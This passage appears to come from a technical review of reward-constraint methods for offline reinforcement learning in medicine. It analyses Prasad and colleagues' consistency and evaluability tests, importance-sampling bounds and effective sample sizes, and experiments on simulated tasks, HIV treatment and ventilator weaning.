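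V_lb = V̄ − (1/N) √[ ln(2/δ)/(N − 1) × Σ (V̂_n − V̂_m)² ] − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

The sum runs over all pairs of trajectories. The middle term measures how widely the single-trajectory estimates scatter, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The last term depends on b, the largest value a single estimate could take. It allows for rare, extreme estimates that make the observed scatter an unreliable measure of the true scatter, and it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the 2 in ln(2/δ) comes from splitting the permitted error between the estimates of the variance and the mean.

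A reward is evaluable if V_lb is at least (1 − Δ_e) times the estimated value of its best policy. With Δ_e = 0.4, the lower bound must be at least 60% of the estimate. Like the ratio in the consistency test, this constraint only makes sense for positive values. If the estimate is −2, 60% of it is −1.2, and no lower bound on the policy's value can reach that.

To express the test in terms of the reward weights, Prasad and colleagues compute a bound for each feature separately. Write μ̂⁽ⁿ⁾ for the estimate of the feature expectations from trajectory n. For feature k they take

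μ_lb[k] = μ̂[k] ∓ (1/N) √[ ln(2/δ)/(N − 1) × Σ (μ̂⁽ⁿ⁾[k] − μ̂⁽ᵐ⁾[k])² ],

with the minus sign if the weight w_k is positive or zero and the plus sign if it is negative. The worst case for a desirable feature is that the policy brings less of it than the estimate, and the worst case for a harmful feature is that it brings more. The test is then

w·μ_lb ≥ (1 − Δ_e) w·μ.

The preprint by Prasad and colleagues reverses this inequality, which would keep the rewards with loose bounds and discard those with tight ones. Its text describes the intended direction, and the published version corrects the formula.

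Prasad and colleagues present w·μ_lb as equal to V_lb apart from the last term. In general it is lower, because it assumes that every feature takes its worst value at once. If freedom from side effects counted as a harm, with weights of 0.5 on relief and −0.5 on freedom from side effects, treatment A would have an estimated value of 1.5. In the archive of 200 records with δ = 0.05, the direct bound, without the last term, is 21% below this estimate. The bound built from separate features is 35% below it, because it combines a low figure for relief with a high figure for freedom from side effects, even though the two figures come from the same records and rise and fall together. This error is on the safe side, and in this example it disappears when the weights are non-negative.

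### Testing the three treatments

Take a treatment with value v and share p of the records. Each of its own records gives the estimate v/p, and all the others give 0. The average is v and the variance is v²(1/p − 1). Inserting these into the inequality, leaving out the last term and treating N − 1 as N, gives the relative drop from the estimate to the lower bound:

relative drop = √[ 2 ln(2/δ) (1/p − 1)/N ].

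The value v cancels out, so the drop depends on how common a treatment is but not on how good it is. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't help either, although it does make the consistency test easier to pass. The results for N = 200 and δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| Treatment | Records | Relative drop | Relative drop with the last term | Passes with Δ_e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.212 | 0.308 | yes |
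| B | 20 | 0.576 | 1.009 | no |
| C | 90 | 0.212 | 0.308 | yes |

Only B fails, so the test rejects the weights that make B the only best treatment, those with w₁ between 1/3 and 2/3.

Passing the test doesn't establish that a policy improves on current practice. At w₁ = 0.7, treatment A is worth 3.1 and passes easily, but its lower bound is about 2.44 even without the last term, and current practice is worth 2.55. The bound is higher than the value of current practice only when w₁ is above 0.746. The test compares a policy's lower bound with the policy's own estimate, while the question Prasad and colleagues started from requires a comparison with the clinicians. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* makes that comparison and treats a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value as a sign that a policy is safe to deploy.

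One can also restrict the policy instead of the reward. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, make much the same case for evaluability, but they build policies from the treatments that clinicians choose most often for each kind of patient. In one version, the policy picks whichever of the k most common treatments had the best average outcome. In data on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, they estimated that such policies were better than current practice on average, while the estimates for policies from standard reinforcement learning varied too much to be useful.

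The designer learns different things from the two approaches. Suppose the designer believes w₁ should be 0.5, which makes B the best treatment. Restricting the policy to the two most common treatments leaves A and C, each worth 2.5. Current practice is worth 2.55, so the designer learns that the archive supports no improvement. If the designer instead moves w₁ to 2/3, the nearest evaluable value on one side, A appears to be optimal and worth 3, although it is still worth 2.5 under the original weights. This seems to be the main risk of the constraint, and the designer can guard against it by also scoring the final policy under the original weights.

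### The last term and the size of the weights

Prasad and colleagues omit the last term of the inequality from their test and say that the threshold Δ_e absorbs it. This would be harmless if the term were about the same size for every policy, but in the example it adds 0.096 to the relative drop for A and 0.433 for B. If someone raised Δ_e to 0.6, B would pass the test with a drop of 0.576, although its full lower bound is below zero. Without the last term, w·μ_lb is a reasonable measure of noise, but it is not a 95% lower bound.

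The cause is the range b, which Prasad and colleagues describe as the maximum achievable value of a policy. In the example, that value is at most 4. But the inequality requires the range of the single-trajectory estimates, which importance weights inflate. Treatment B is worth 3 and its share is 0.1, so each record of B gives an estimate of 3/0.1 = 30.

Longer sequences make this far worse. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied a simplified version of the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. They scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and limited each trajectory to 20 steps. A single importance-sampling estimate could still be as large as about 10^9.4 (2.5 billion). The largest they saw in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The empirical Bernstein inequality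 gave a 95% lower bound of −129,703 on the expected total reward, which cannot be negative.

Thomas and colleagues solved this by capping the estimates. Replacing every estimate above some threshold with the threshold can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The bound then depends on the threshold instead of the enormous range. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and computed the bound from the rest. In the mountain car task, the best threshold was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154. An evaluability test could use this bound without absorbing anything into Δ_e.

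### How many records really count

A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, (Σ w_n)²/Σ w_n², where w_n is the importance weight of trajectory n. It equals N, the number of trajectories, if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if one trajectory has nearly all the weight. It is 90 for treatment A and 20 for treatment B, which are the numbers of matching records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, likewise describe importance sampling as picking out the trajectories that match the new policy.

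In the example, the relative drop depends only on the effective sample size n_e and the total N:

relative drop = √[ 2 ln(2/δ) (1/n_e − 1/N) ].

With 200 records and Δ_e = 0.4, a treatment therefore needs at least 38 matching records to pass.

Long protocols leave few matching records, a problem known in the literature as the curse of horizon. If a protocol agrees with the clinicians on 90% of hourly decisions, it matches about 12% of whole trajectories over 20 hours but only 0.05% over 72. In an archive of 200 patients, that is about 24 patients for the 20-hour protocol and most likely none for the 72-hour one. Reducing the relative drop to 0.4 would take about 330 records for the shorter protocol and about 91,000 for the longer one, even without the last term.

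Per-decision weights and discounting reduce this problem. A patient whose treatment matched the protocol for ten hours still contributes to the estimate for those ten hours. With γ = 0.9, the first 20 hours make up 88% of the total of a constant reward, so later hours matter little. But some features depend on late events. Only trajectories that matched the protocol for two days can contribute to the estimate of a penalty for spending more than 48 hours on the machine.

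In an example from rheumatoid arthritis treatment, Matsson repeatedly split 1,565 patients into two halves, learned a policy from one and evaluated it on the other. On average, the evaluation had 779 trajectories but an effective sample size of only 3. Changing the policy to give every treatment at least a 1% chance of selection raised this to 5. In the formula above, an effective sample size of 3 gives a relative drop of more than 1.5, so no sensible Δ_e would let the reward pass.

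More refined versions of importance sampling may not fix this. Gottesman and colleagues tried four of them on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found all four unreliable, including two that also used a model of the policy's value to reduce the noise.

### One archive and many candidate rewards

The Bernstein bound holds for a single policy chosen before looking at the records. A search for evaluable rewards tests many policies on the same records, and each test is another opportunity for a poor policy to look good by chance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives the simplest case, in which two tests can each wrongly pass a policy with probability δ, and the probability that at least one does so can be as high as 2δ. Prasad and colleagues use one batch for all their candidate weights and don't correct for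 the repeated testing.

The usual correction is to divide δ by the number of tests. For 100 candidate weights, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. This raises the relative drop for A, with the last term included, from 0.308 to about 0.53. With Δ_e = 0.4, no reward in the example would then be evaluable.

This correction is stricter than necessary because the 100 weights lead to only three policies. All weights above 2/3 lead to A, and since every record of A has the same scores, a bound that holds for A under one of these weights holds under all of them. Correcting for three policies gives a relative drop of 0.367, and A and C pass again. With real patients, outcomes vary within a treatment, so the same policy's estimated value could be too high under one set of weights and too low under another. One could then bound each feature from above and below, which takes a few bounds per policy but still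 covers every weight.

Policies are hard to count when an algorithm learns them from the same records, because the correction must cover every policy the algorithm could have returned. Correcting for all 2²⁰ deterministic policies of a problem with twenty states and two actions would give even a policy with 45% of the records a relative drop of 0.92. The increase is surprisingly modest for so many policies because the drop depends on the number of tests only through its logarithm. Maurer and Pontil also extend their inequality to hold for whole classes of functions at once, provided the class is not too rich.

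Thomas and colleagues avoid the count by setting data aside. Their policy improvement method uses a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate policy and the remaining four fifths for one safety test. The method returns the policy if the lower bound on its performance is above a chosen level, and otherwise returns no policy. In the example, the test would use 160 records.

| Error control | Relative drop for A |
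|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | 0.31 |
| One test on 160 separate records | 0.36 |
| Correction for three policies | 0.37 |
| Correction for 100 candidate weights | 0.53 |
| Correction for 2²⁰ policies | 0.92 |

The separate test loses about as much precision as correcting for three policies, and the loss stays the same however many candidates the designer considers beforehand. But it assesses only one policy, so it can't define the evaluable set, which requires a verdict on every weight vector. A designer could still explore the weights on one part of the archive, settle on a reward, and test its policy once on the rest. In the example, however, the smaller part would contain 40 records, of which only about four would show B. Thomas and colleagues warn that, with few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look certain to pass and then fail.

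Newer research tries to avoid splitting the data. *SNPL* (2025) chooses the policy with a stable algorithm, whose choice depends only weakly on any single record, so the same data can also support a valid confidence interval. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions research from 2023 on bounds that hold for several policies simultaneously. That research covers only on-policy data, which is collected by running the policies themselves. A hospital with a fixed archive doesn't have such data.

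The number of tests can be very large in practice. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies for setting ventilators on records of 1,118 intensive care admissions. They combined short-term and final outcomes using six weightings and evaluated 138,240 policies. If each evaluation had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a policy, there could be about 6,900 wrong approvals. At first, 17,182 policies looked good, but 44% of these did poorly when evaluated under the other weightings. The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible explanation, but the policies may instead have suited only one set of priorities, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

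### What better estimators would change

The evaluable set depends on the estimation method as well as on the records. In the example, all the noise comes from the number of matching records. If chance had put 24 records of B in the archive instead of 20, importance sampling would have estimated the value of B at 3.6, even though all of them show a value of 3. Averaging the records of B gives 3 in both cases.

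Real outcomes vary, so this average would also have some error. Suppose the value of B to individual patients has a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of 20 patients then has a standard error of 0.34, and an ordinary 95% lower bound is about 19% below the estimate. B would pass with Δ_e = 0.4, and every permitted weight would be evaluable. B would need about 415 records in total, instead of 200, to pass with importance sampling and the Bernstein bound, even if outcomes did not vary.

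For sequences of decisions, the counterpart of this average is the plug-in estimator, which works backwards from the last step using the average reward and the average value of the next state for each state and action in the data. Wang and colleagues (September 2026) add confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many artificial data sets to see how much it varies. They build a model of the environment from the recorded transitions, use it to generate new trajectories under the behaviour policy, and re-estimate the new policy's value each time. The model can join pieces of different patients' records into a path that no single patient followed, so the method doesn't depend on finding complete matches.

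In a simulated problem with two states and ten steps, the method's 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36 with 100 trajectories, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole trajectories and 1.77 for resampling single transitions. All three methods' intervals contained the true value 92% or 93% of the time. But in a harder task, where an agent walks along a cliff, the method's intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time with 50 trajectories, and 95% with 500. The guarantee is for large samples, and it requires data on every state and action that the new policy would encounter. A list of 32 measurements for each patient and hour has far too many possible values for simple counting.

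*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by simulating the new policy in a learned model, then correcting the model's error with reweighted real trajectories. In a sepsis simulator, its 95% interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.58 for importance sampling. Its guarantee also holds only for large samples. Engelhardt, who co-wrote the original work on admissible rewards, is also a co-author of this paper.

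The choice of bound also matters. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compare their exact bound with two approximate ones, the t-test and the bootstrap. They call methods based on the approximate bounds "semi-safe" because these methods rely on false but reasonable assumptions. On simulated data whose large values resemble those of importance sampling, the exact bound was never too high in 100,000 trials, although an error rate of 5% was allowed. The bootstrap's error rate was close to 5%. With a t-test, even plain importance sampling would give B a relative drop of only 0.35, and B would pass. The approximation is acceptable here because the t-test bound would be too high in only about 3% of archives like this one.

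A larger evaluable set is an advantage only if the bounds contain the true value. Mandyam and colleagues also tried treating artificial trajectories as real. In the sepsis simulator, this gave an interval only 0.008 wide that missed the true value. An evaluability test based on such intervals would accept almost any reward.

Mandyam and colleagues also used real hospital records of patients receiving potassium to estimate the value of higher doses from patients on lower ones. They had records of patients on higher doses too, so they could check the estimates against the true value, 0.746. Their new method and importance sampling both gave intervals 1.19 wide, and importance sampling with a bootstrap gave 1.09. If the new method's interval were centred on the true value, its lower end would be about 80% below that value, twice the drop that Δ_e = 0.4 allows. They attribute the lack of improvement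 to the poor quality of the model they learned from these records.

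## Requiring both constraints, and the experiments

Prasad and colleagues call a reward admissible if it satisfies both constraints. Consistency guards against policies that depart from practice because the designer forgot something, and evaluability against policies that nobody can check. In the three-treatment example, with Δ_c = 1.25 and Δ_e = 0.4, each constraint allows some weights that the other rules out. Under evaluability alone, a designer could set w₁ = 1, which ignores side effects and makes treatment A best. The 90 records for A are enough to evaluate it, but current practice achieves only 64% of A's value. Under consistency alone, the designer could set w₁ = 0.5, which makes B best, but would have only 20 records to evaluate it. Both constraints are satisfied only when w₁ is between 0.271 and 0.333 or between 0.667 and 0.729, an eighth of the full range.

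Another reason to combine the constraints is that the evaluability test screens out consistency verdicts that depend on too few records. In the earlier example, w₁ = 0.5 can fail the consistency test merely because the few records of B give a poor estimate of its value. Chance variation in the number of matching records typically shifts the estimate by about 21% for B and 8% for A.

Consistency helps in return by limiting the best policy's estimated value, under any admissible reward, to Δ_c times that of current practice. This is useful because estimates far above practice are often errors. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* reports that, in sepsis, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat most of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data showed poor outcomes for the usual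 treatment and included few cases of minimal treatment. A model-based estimate from the same records valued a learned policy at about 70, although the physicians' practice was worth about 30 and a hospital where no patient died would score only about 50. A consistency test with Δ_c = 2 would reject this result, because practice achieves only 43% of the estimated best value and the test requires at least half.

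In the sepsis example, however, the reward was survival, so the problem was the estimate. Both tests can stop a bad policy by rejecting a sensible reward, but a designer who responded by changing the reward would not fix the estimate.

The consistency test also guards against departures from practice only indirectly. It limits how much better than practice a policy may appear to be, and a policy can stay within that limit while treating most patients differently. At w₁ = 0.7, which is admissible, the best policy gives everyone treatment A, as it does at w₁ = 1, although more than half of the clinicians choose something else. The abstract of the preprint by Prasad and colleagues describes policies that stay close to past behaviour, whereas the published abstract refers to closeness in performance, which is a more accurate description of the test.

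### Moving a proposed reward to a nearby admissible one

A designer usually starts with some idea of the weights, so Prasad and colleagues look for admissible weights close to the designer's own. They adapt follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method for making a series of decisions without knowing the future. At each step, it adds a little randomness to the running totals of how well each option has done, then chooses the option with the best total. Kalai and Vempala show in *Efficient Algorithms for On-line Optimization* that the results are, on average, nearly as good as those of the best single decision in hindsight.

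Huang and colleagues had used the method as a game between an agent that chooses policies and an opponent that chooses the worst consistent reward. Prasad and colleagues replace the opponent's move with a search for the weights nearest to the designer's. Each round of their routine has four steps:

1. Add up the weights found in earlier rounds and add a random number to the total for each feature.
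2. Train a policy to maximise the resulting reward.
3. Estimate the policy's feature expectations from the records, perturb them at random, and use them to write the two constraints as half-spaces of permitted weights.
4. Find the weights in those half-spaces that are closest to the designer's original weights.

After the last round, the routine averages the weights from all rounds. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies trained during those rounds.

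Suppose a designer proposes w = (0.9, 0.1) in the treatment example, and leave out the random numbers. Treatment A is best and worth 3.7, so practice achieves 69% of the best value, less than the required 80%. The consistency constraint for A is w·(μ − Δ_c μ_b) ≤ 0, or

0.8125w₁ − 2.1875w₂ ≤ 0.

If the weights sum to 1, this is the limit w₁ ≤ 0.729 found earlier. The nearest permitted weights are therefore (0.729, 0.271), which also pass the evaluability test. These are fairly far from the designer's weights, but the best policy still gives everyone A.

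The size of the random numbers matters, but the published description is unclear about it, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose a scale. The perturbation is described as small, but the printed algorithm draws each number from between 0 and k√T, where k is the number of features and T the number of rounds. For three features and twenty rounds, the upper limit is 13.4, so the three numbers sum to about 20 on average. The weights from the nineteen earlier rounds sum to at most 19 in absolute value, so the noise is about as large as the accumulated weights even in the last round. The printed formula also puts the random number inside the sum over earlier rounds, which would multiply it by the number of those rounds.

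Huang and colleagues prove that the error of their original game shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the proof relies on the opponent's move and doesn't cover the modified routine. Even for the original game, twenty rounds are too few for a useful bound. With three features, the bound on the error is 26 at 90% confidence, while the reward for a single step can't exceed 3. Separately, whether the routine's half-spaces and averages are valid depends on the shape of the admissible set.

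The alternative is to test a grid of weights. With three features and steps of 0.2, there are 102 weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1, and the designer can train a policy for each. With ten features, there are about 28,000. In the preprint, Prasad and colleagues report that a round of their routine takes about 42 seconds with three or 100 features. They padded the longer feature lists with random noise, so the experiment measures the time per round but not how well the search works when many features matter.

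### Mountain Car and Acrobot

Prasad and colleagues first tested the constraints on simulated tasks with known goals. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its end above a given height. For each task, they trained an expert with a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal. They then recorded 1,000 trajectories in which the expert usually chose actions it rated highly but sometimes chose others.

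These conditions favour the method. The demonstrators are noisy versions of a good policy, so the assumption behind consistency is roughly true by design. Their random choices also give every action some chance of appearing in the data. The researchers know the exact probabilities of these choices, whereas a hospital has to estimate them for its own data.

The candidate rewards had three features. For Mountain Car, these were the car's position, its velocity and an indicator equal to 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. For Acrobot, they were the cosine of the first link's angle, the link's angular velocity and a similar indicator. Prasad and colleagues swept over a grid of weights, trained a policy for each, and kept the weights that passed both tests. At thresholds they describe as arbitrarily chosen, these weights formed clusters, typically with positive weights on reaching the goal.

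They then tightened the thresholds until only three weight vectors remained for each task. The table includes the HIV simulator, whose features are the amount of virus, the number of immune cells that attack it, and drug use.

| Task | Three remaining weight vectors | Δ_c | Δ_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Acrobot | (−0.2, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.2, 0), (−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.29 |
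| HIV simulator | (0, 0.4, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.4, −0.4) | 1.20 | 0.28 |

The thresholds are strict. With Δ_c = 1.10, the demonstrators must achieve at least 91% of the best policy's value. Prasad and colleagues accordingly call Δ_c small in the table's caption, but in the main text they say they chose a large one so that the policy could depart from the demonstrations.

Two of the three vectors for each control task put most of their weight on the goal, which is encouraging. The others are harder to interpret. One Acrobot vector gives the goal no weight and instead rewards raising the first link. One Mountain Car vector puts −0.4 on velocity, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that this encourages the car to reverse first, as it must to gain momentum. They call this reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide learning towards the real goal. This is plausible, but they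 don't report learning speed. With about a hundred candidates and noisy estimates, an odd vector could also pass both constraints by chance.

### Simulated HIV treatment

The HIV simulator comes from *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006), a study of when patients could safely interrupt their treatment. Every five days, the policy chooses one of two drugs, both or neither. The simulator tracks six quantities, such as infected cells and free virus, with nonlinear equations, though Prasad and colleagues call the system linear. An infected patient can settle into one of two stable states. The immune system either controls the virus without drugs or has collapsed.

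Prasad and colleagues give the true weights as (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4) for virus, immune cells and drugs. They ran their routine for twenty rounds with Δ_c = 2.0 and Δ_e = 0.8. These thresholds are loose, since the demonstrators need to achieve only half of the best value and the lower bound only a fifth of the estimate. They started from (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3), a designer's guess that virus and drugs are bad and immune cells are good, and the routine moved these weights to (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32). From (0, 1, 0), which rewards only immune cells, it moved to (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04).

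Prasad and colleagues conclude that the routine moves a flawed reward toward the true one. For the first starting point, whether this holds depends heavily on the sign of the third weight, which is positive in the stated true reward and negative in the result. The table gives straight-line distances to the stated weights and to the same weights with the sign of the third reversed.

| Weights | Distance to (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | Distance to (−0.1, 0.5, −0.4) |
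|---|---|---|
| First start, (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| First result, (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32) | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Second start, (0, 1, 0) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Second result, (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Measured against the stated weights, the first run closed only 8% of the distance. With the sign reversed, it closed 64%.

The simulator's original cost function helps decide which is right. Ernst and colleagues assign a cost of 9,800 to each use of the first drug and 180 to each use of the second. A weight of +0.4 can reproduce these costs only if the drug feature is negative, and the learned weight of −0.32 would then reward giving drugs. But Prasad and colleagues describe negative weights on this feature as penalties on treatment, so the feature must be positive and the true weight should be −0.4. The stated sign is probably a misprint, and the result is better than a literal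 reading suggests.

Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about the drug weight. In the first run the weight only moved from −0.33 to −0.32, so nearly all of its value came from the designer's guess. The three vectors that survived the strict thresholds include both positive and negative drug weights. The scale of the reward probably explains this. In the healthy state that Ernst and colleagues describe, immune cells add about 353 million to the reward at each step, while giving both drugs subtracts about 10,000. The strategy they learned also stops both drugs after about 380 days. Two tests based on total value can hardly detect whether a reward penalizes or favors drug use, even though side effects matter to patients.

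### Weaning patients from ventilators

The ventilator study builds on *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, in which Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) learned a policy for ventilation and sedation from 1,800 hospital admissions and compared it with practice in 664 others. Seven constants set the relative importance of the parts of their reward, which included a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator. They found that the results were quite sensitive to this weighting and suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy. They also found fewer reintubations among patients whose treatment agreed with the policy. This doesn't show that the policy would help, because clinicians and the policy may agree more often about patients who are recovering smoothly.

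For the later study, Prasad and colleagues used 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. They trained policies on 3,000 and kept 3,883 for testing. All the patients had left hospital alive. The reason given in the earlier study for excluding deaths was that deaths in intensive care largely have causes other than weaning, but excluding them could hide some of the worst consequences of taking patients off the ventilator too early.

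With Δ_c = 1.8 and Δ_e = 0.4, Prasad and colleagues found that the two sets overlapped substantially. The admitted weights clustered at large negative values for the duration penalty. A negative weight turns this penalty into a reward, so these weights favour keeping patients on the ventilator longer. Prasad and colleagues see this as a sign of the caution they expected from clinicians. When a designer proposed penalising only duration, with weights (1, 0, 0), the routine returned (0.72, 0.14, 0.14), which adds penalties for reintubation and abnormal vital signs.

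The printed formula for duration makes these results difficult to interpret. For a patient who has spent D hours on the ventilator, the feature is

−min(0, tanh(0.1(D − 48))).

This feature is 0.98 at 24 hours, 0.10 at 47 hours, and 0 from 48 hours onwards. A positive weight would therefore reward ventilation during the first two days and never penalise it afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of the described penalty for more than 48 hours. Replacing min with max would match the description, because the feature would then be 0 until 48 hours and −0.83 at 60 hours.

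Both tests require positive values, but with the corrected feature, all three features are penalties and can never be positive. Any reward with non-negative weights then has a value of zero or less, so (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) could not meaningfully pass. Negative weights make the penalties positive, so requiring positive values could by itself produce the cluster that Prasad and colleagues attribute to clinical caution. Adding a constant to the reward would solve this, as it did in their two-dimensional map illustration, but they mention no constant for the ventilator study.

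The other two features also have problems. The printed test for abnormal vital signs counts every reading below the upper limit as abnormal, including normal ones, and misses readings above it, probably because of a misprint. The reintubation penalty applies to every hour off the machine if the patient needs the tube again at any later time. The penalty therefore depends on clinicians' later actions, which breaks the assumption behind per-decision importance sampling and may bias the estimates for this feature.

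### How much easier the policies became to evaluate

Prasad and colleagues measured the benefit of the routine by comparing the policy's effective sample size before and after the routine changed the weights. They cut the test trajectories to about 20 hourly steps and tried four starting points. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, assuming one trajectory for each of the 3,883 test admissions. The relative drop uses the formula derived earlier with δ = 0.05.

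| Designer's weights | Final weights | Effective sample size | Final share of test set | Final relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | 8 → 14 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.07, 0.77, 0.16) | 304 → 352 | 9.1% | 0.14 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.15, −0.21, 0.66) | 32 → 37 | 1.0% | 0.44 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | 16 → 33 | 0.8% | 0.47 |

The effective sample size rose every time and doubled for equal weights. But three of the four final policies still had the equivalent of fewer than 40 matching patients out of thousands. Keeping the relative drop to at most 0.4 would require about 46. On this rough calculation, only the reward centred on reintubation would pass the evaluability test at Prasad and colleagues' threshold. The formula assumes that all matching patients have the same outcome and ignores discounting, so the actual drops could be larger or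 smaller. Prasad and colleagues don't report the lower bounds, which would show whether each policy passes.

Rhee (2026) used a stricter standard in a study of stroke treatment, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. The effective sample size was about 94 among 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, which is below a commonly recommended minimum of 10%, so Rhee ruled out importance sampling. None of the four ventilator policies reaches 10% either, although the one centred on reintubation comes close.

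The choice of starting reward also affected the effective sample size far more than the routine did. Moving from (1, 0, 0) to its nearby admissible reward added the equivalent of six patients, while starting from (0, 1, 0) gave 304 before any correction. A designer who mainly wanted to be able to evaluate the policy would learn more from comparing a few very different rewards than from adjusting one. Prasad and colleagues give one figure for each starting point. It would help to see how much the effective sample size varies between runs, since the routine is random and an increase from 32 to 37 could easily be noise.

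The experiment measures how well the records cover a policy. It can't show whether patients would do better, because no clinician followed any of the policies. Prasad and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, and a hospital that trusted its clinicians more or less would choose different thresholds and get a different set of admissible rewards.

Rhee's study also points to a source of error that neither constraint addresses. Rhee's first rewards scored patients by their disability three months after the stroke, which reflects how ill they were on arrival as well as how well the treatment worked. With one of these rewards, a learned policy appeared to improve on the physicians by 0.0101, a highly significant result. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. Reintubation and abnormal vital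 signs probably also reflect how ill a patient was initially, so a reward built on them could pass both tests and still give a policy credit for treating healthier patients.

### Changes since the preprint

The preprint used the same 6,883 admissions and the same simulated tasks, so it offers a rough check on how stable the results are. Its definitions differed, and its thresholds were much looser. For the ventilator study, Prasad and colleagues set ε = 0.9, which let the best policy's value be up to ten times that of practice, compared with 1.8 times in the published version. They also set the evaluability threshold to 0.9, so the lower bound had to reach only a tenth of the estimate. For Acrobot they set it to 1.8, which allowed a lower bound well below zero.

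None of the nine weight vectors that met the strictest thresholds in the preprint reappears in the published table. For Mountain Car, the preprint's three vectors included (0, 0, 1), which rewards only reaching the goal and comes closest to the expert's reward. For HIV, they included (0.4, 0.6, 0), which rewards having more virus. None of the published HIV vectors gives the virus a positive weight, which is more sensible.

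The HIV weights returned by the routine, however, are identical to two decimal places in both versions and for both starting points. The preprint used ε = 1, which removes the upper limit on the best policy's value, and the routine adds random numbers in every round. An exact match under such different constraints would be surprising, so the published figures may come from the earlier run.

The effective sample sizes in the ventilator study changed a great deal.

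| Designer's weights | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 2.0 → 13.3 | 8 → 14 |
| Reintubation only | 24.6 → 32.7 | 304 → 352 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 → 119.1 | 32 → 37 |
| Equal weights | 79.9 → 95.6 | 16 → 33 |

The routine increased the effective sample size in all eight cases, which is the best evidence that it does what Prasad and colleagues intended. The starting figures describe policies trained before the routine changes anything, so they should not depend on how the constraints are defined. Yet the starting figure for reintubation is twelve times higher in the published version. The change from single-step importance weights to full products may explain the difference, or the researchers may have retrained the policies or cut the trajectories differently.

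The admitted ventilator rewards also changed between versions. In the preprint, they clustered at large weights on the penalty for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. In the published version, they clustered at large negative weights on duration. Both versions interpret the cluster as a sign of clinicians' caution about weaning. Clinicians may well be cautious, but the cluster is weak evidence of this because it moved so much when the definitions and thresholds changed.

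## Hedging across all consistent rewards instead of narrowing further

When Prasad and colleagues changed their definitions, it changed which ventilator rewards they admitted, so a designer who chooses one of those rewards may be relying on a detail of the tests. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the consistent set, instead keep every consistent reward and look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them.

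In the three-treatment example with Δ_c = 1.25, w₁ can be anything from 0.271 to 0.729. Treatments A and C could each be worth as little as 1.81 in this range, but B is always worth 3, so a hospital that chose B wouldn't need to know w₁.

### A game against the worst consistent reward

Huang and colleagues set up the choice as a game. An agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then chooses the consistent reward under which that policy does worst. Maxmin learning looks for the policy with the highest value in this worst case:

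max over μ of (min over consistent w of w·μ).

The agent can randomise between policies, but the adversary must use one reward for the whole task. Inverse reward design, an earlier method, instead plans against the worst reward separately for each step or trajectory, which Huang and colleagues think may be too pessimistic. They approximate the maxmin solution with follow-the-perturbed-leader, which Prasad and colleagues later adapted.

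In an example with two routes across a grid, the expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. The expert falls 20 short of the best route under the second reward, which is within the tolerance ε = 25, so both rewards are consistent with the expert's behavior. The top route earns 70 in the worst case and the bottom route earns 90, so maxmin learning takes the bottom route, although the expert never did. Apprenticeship learning, which requires a policy to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward, would stay with the top route because the bottom one earns 10 less under the first reward.

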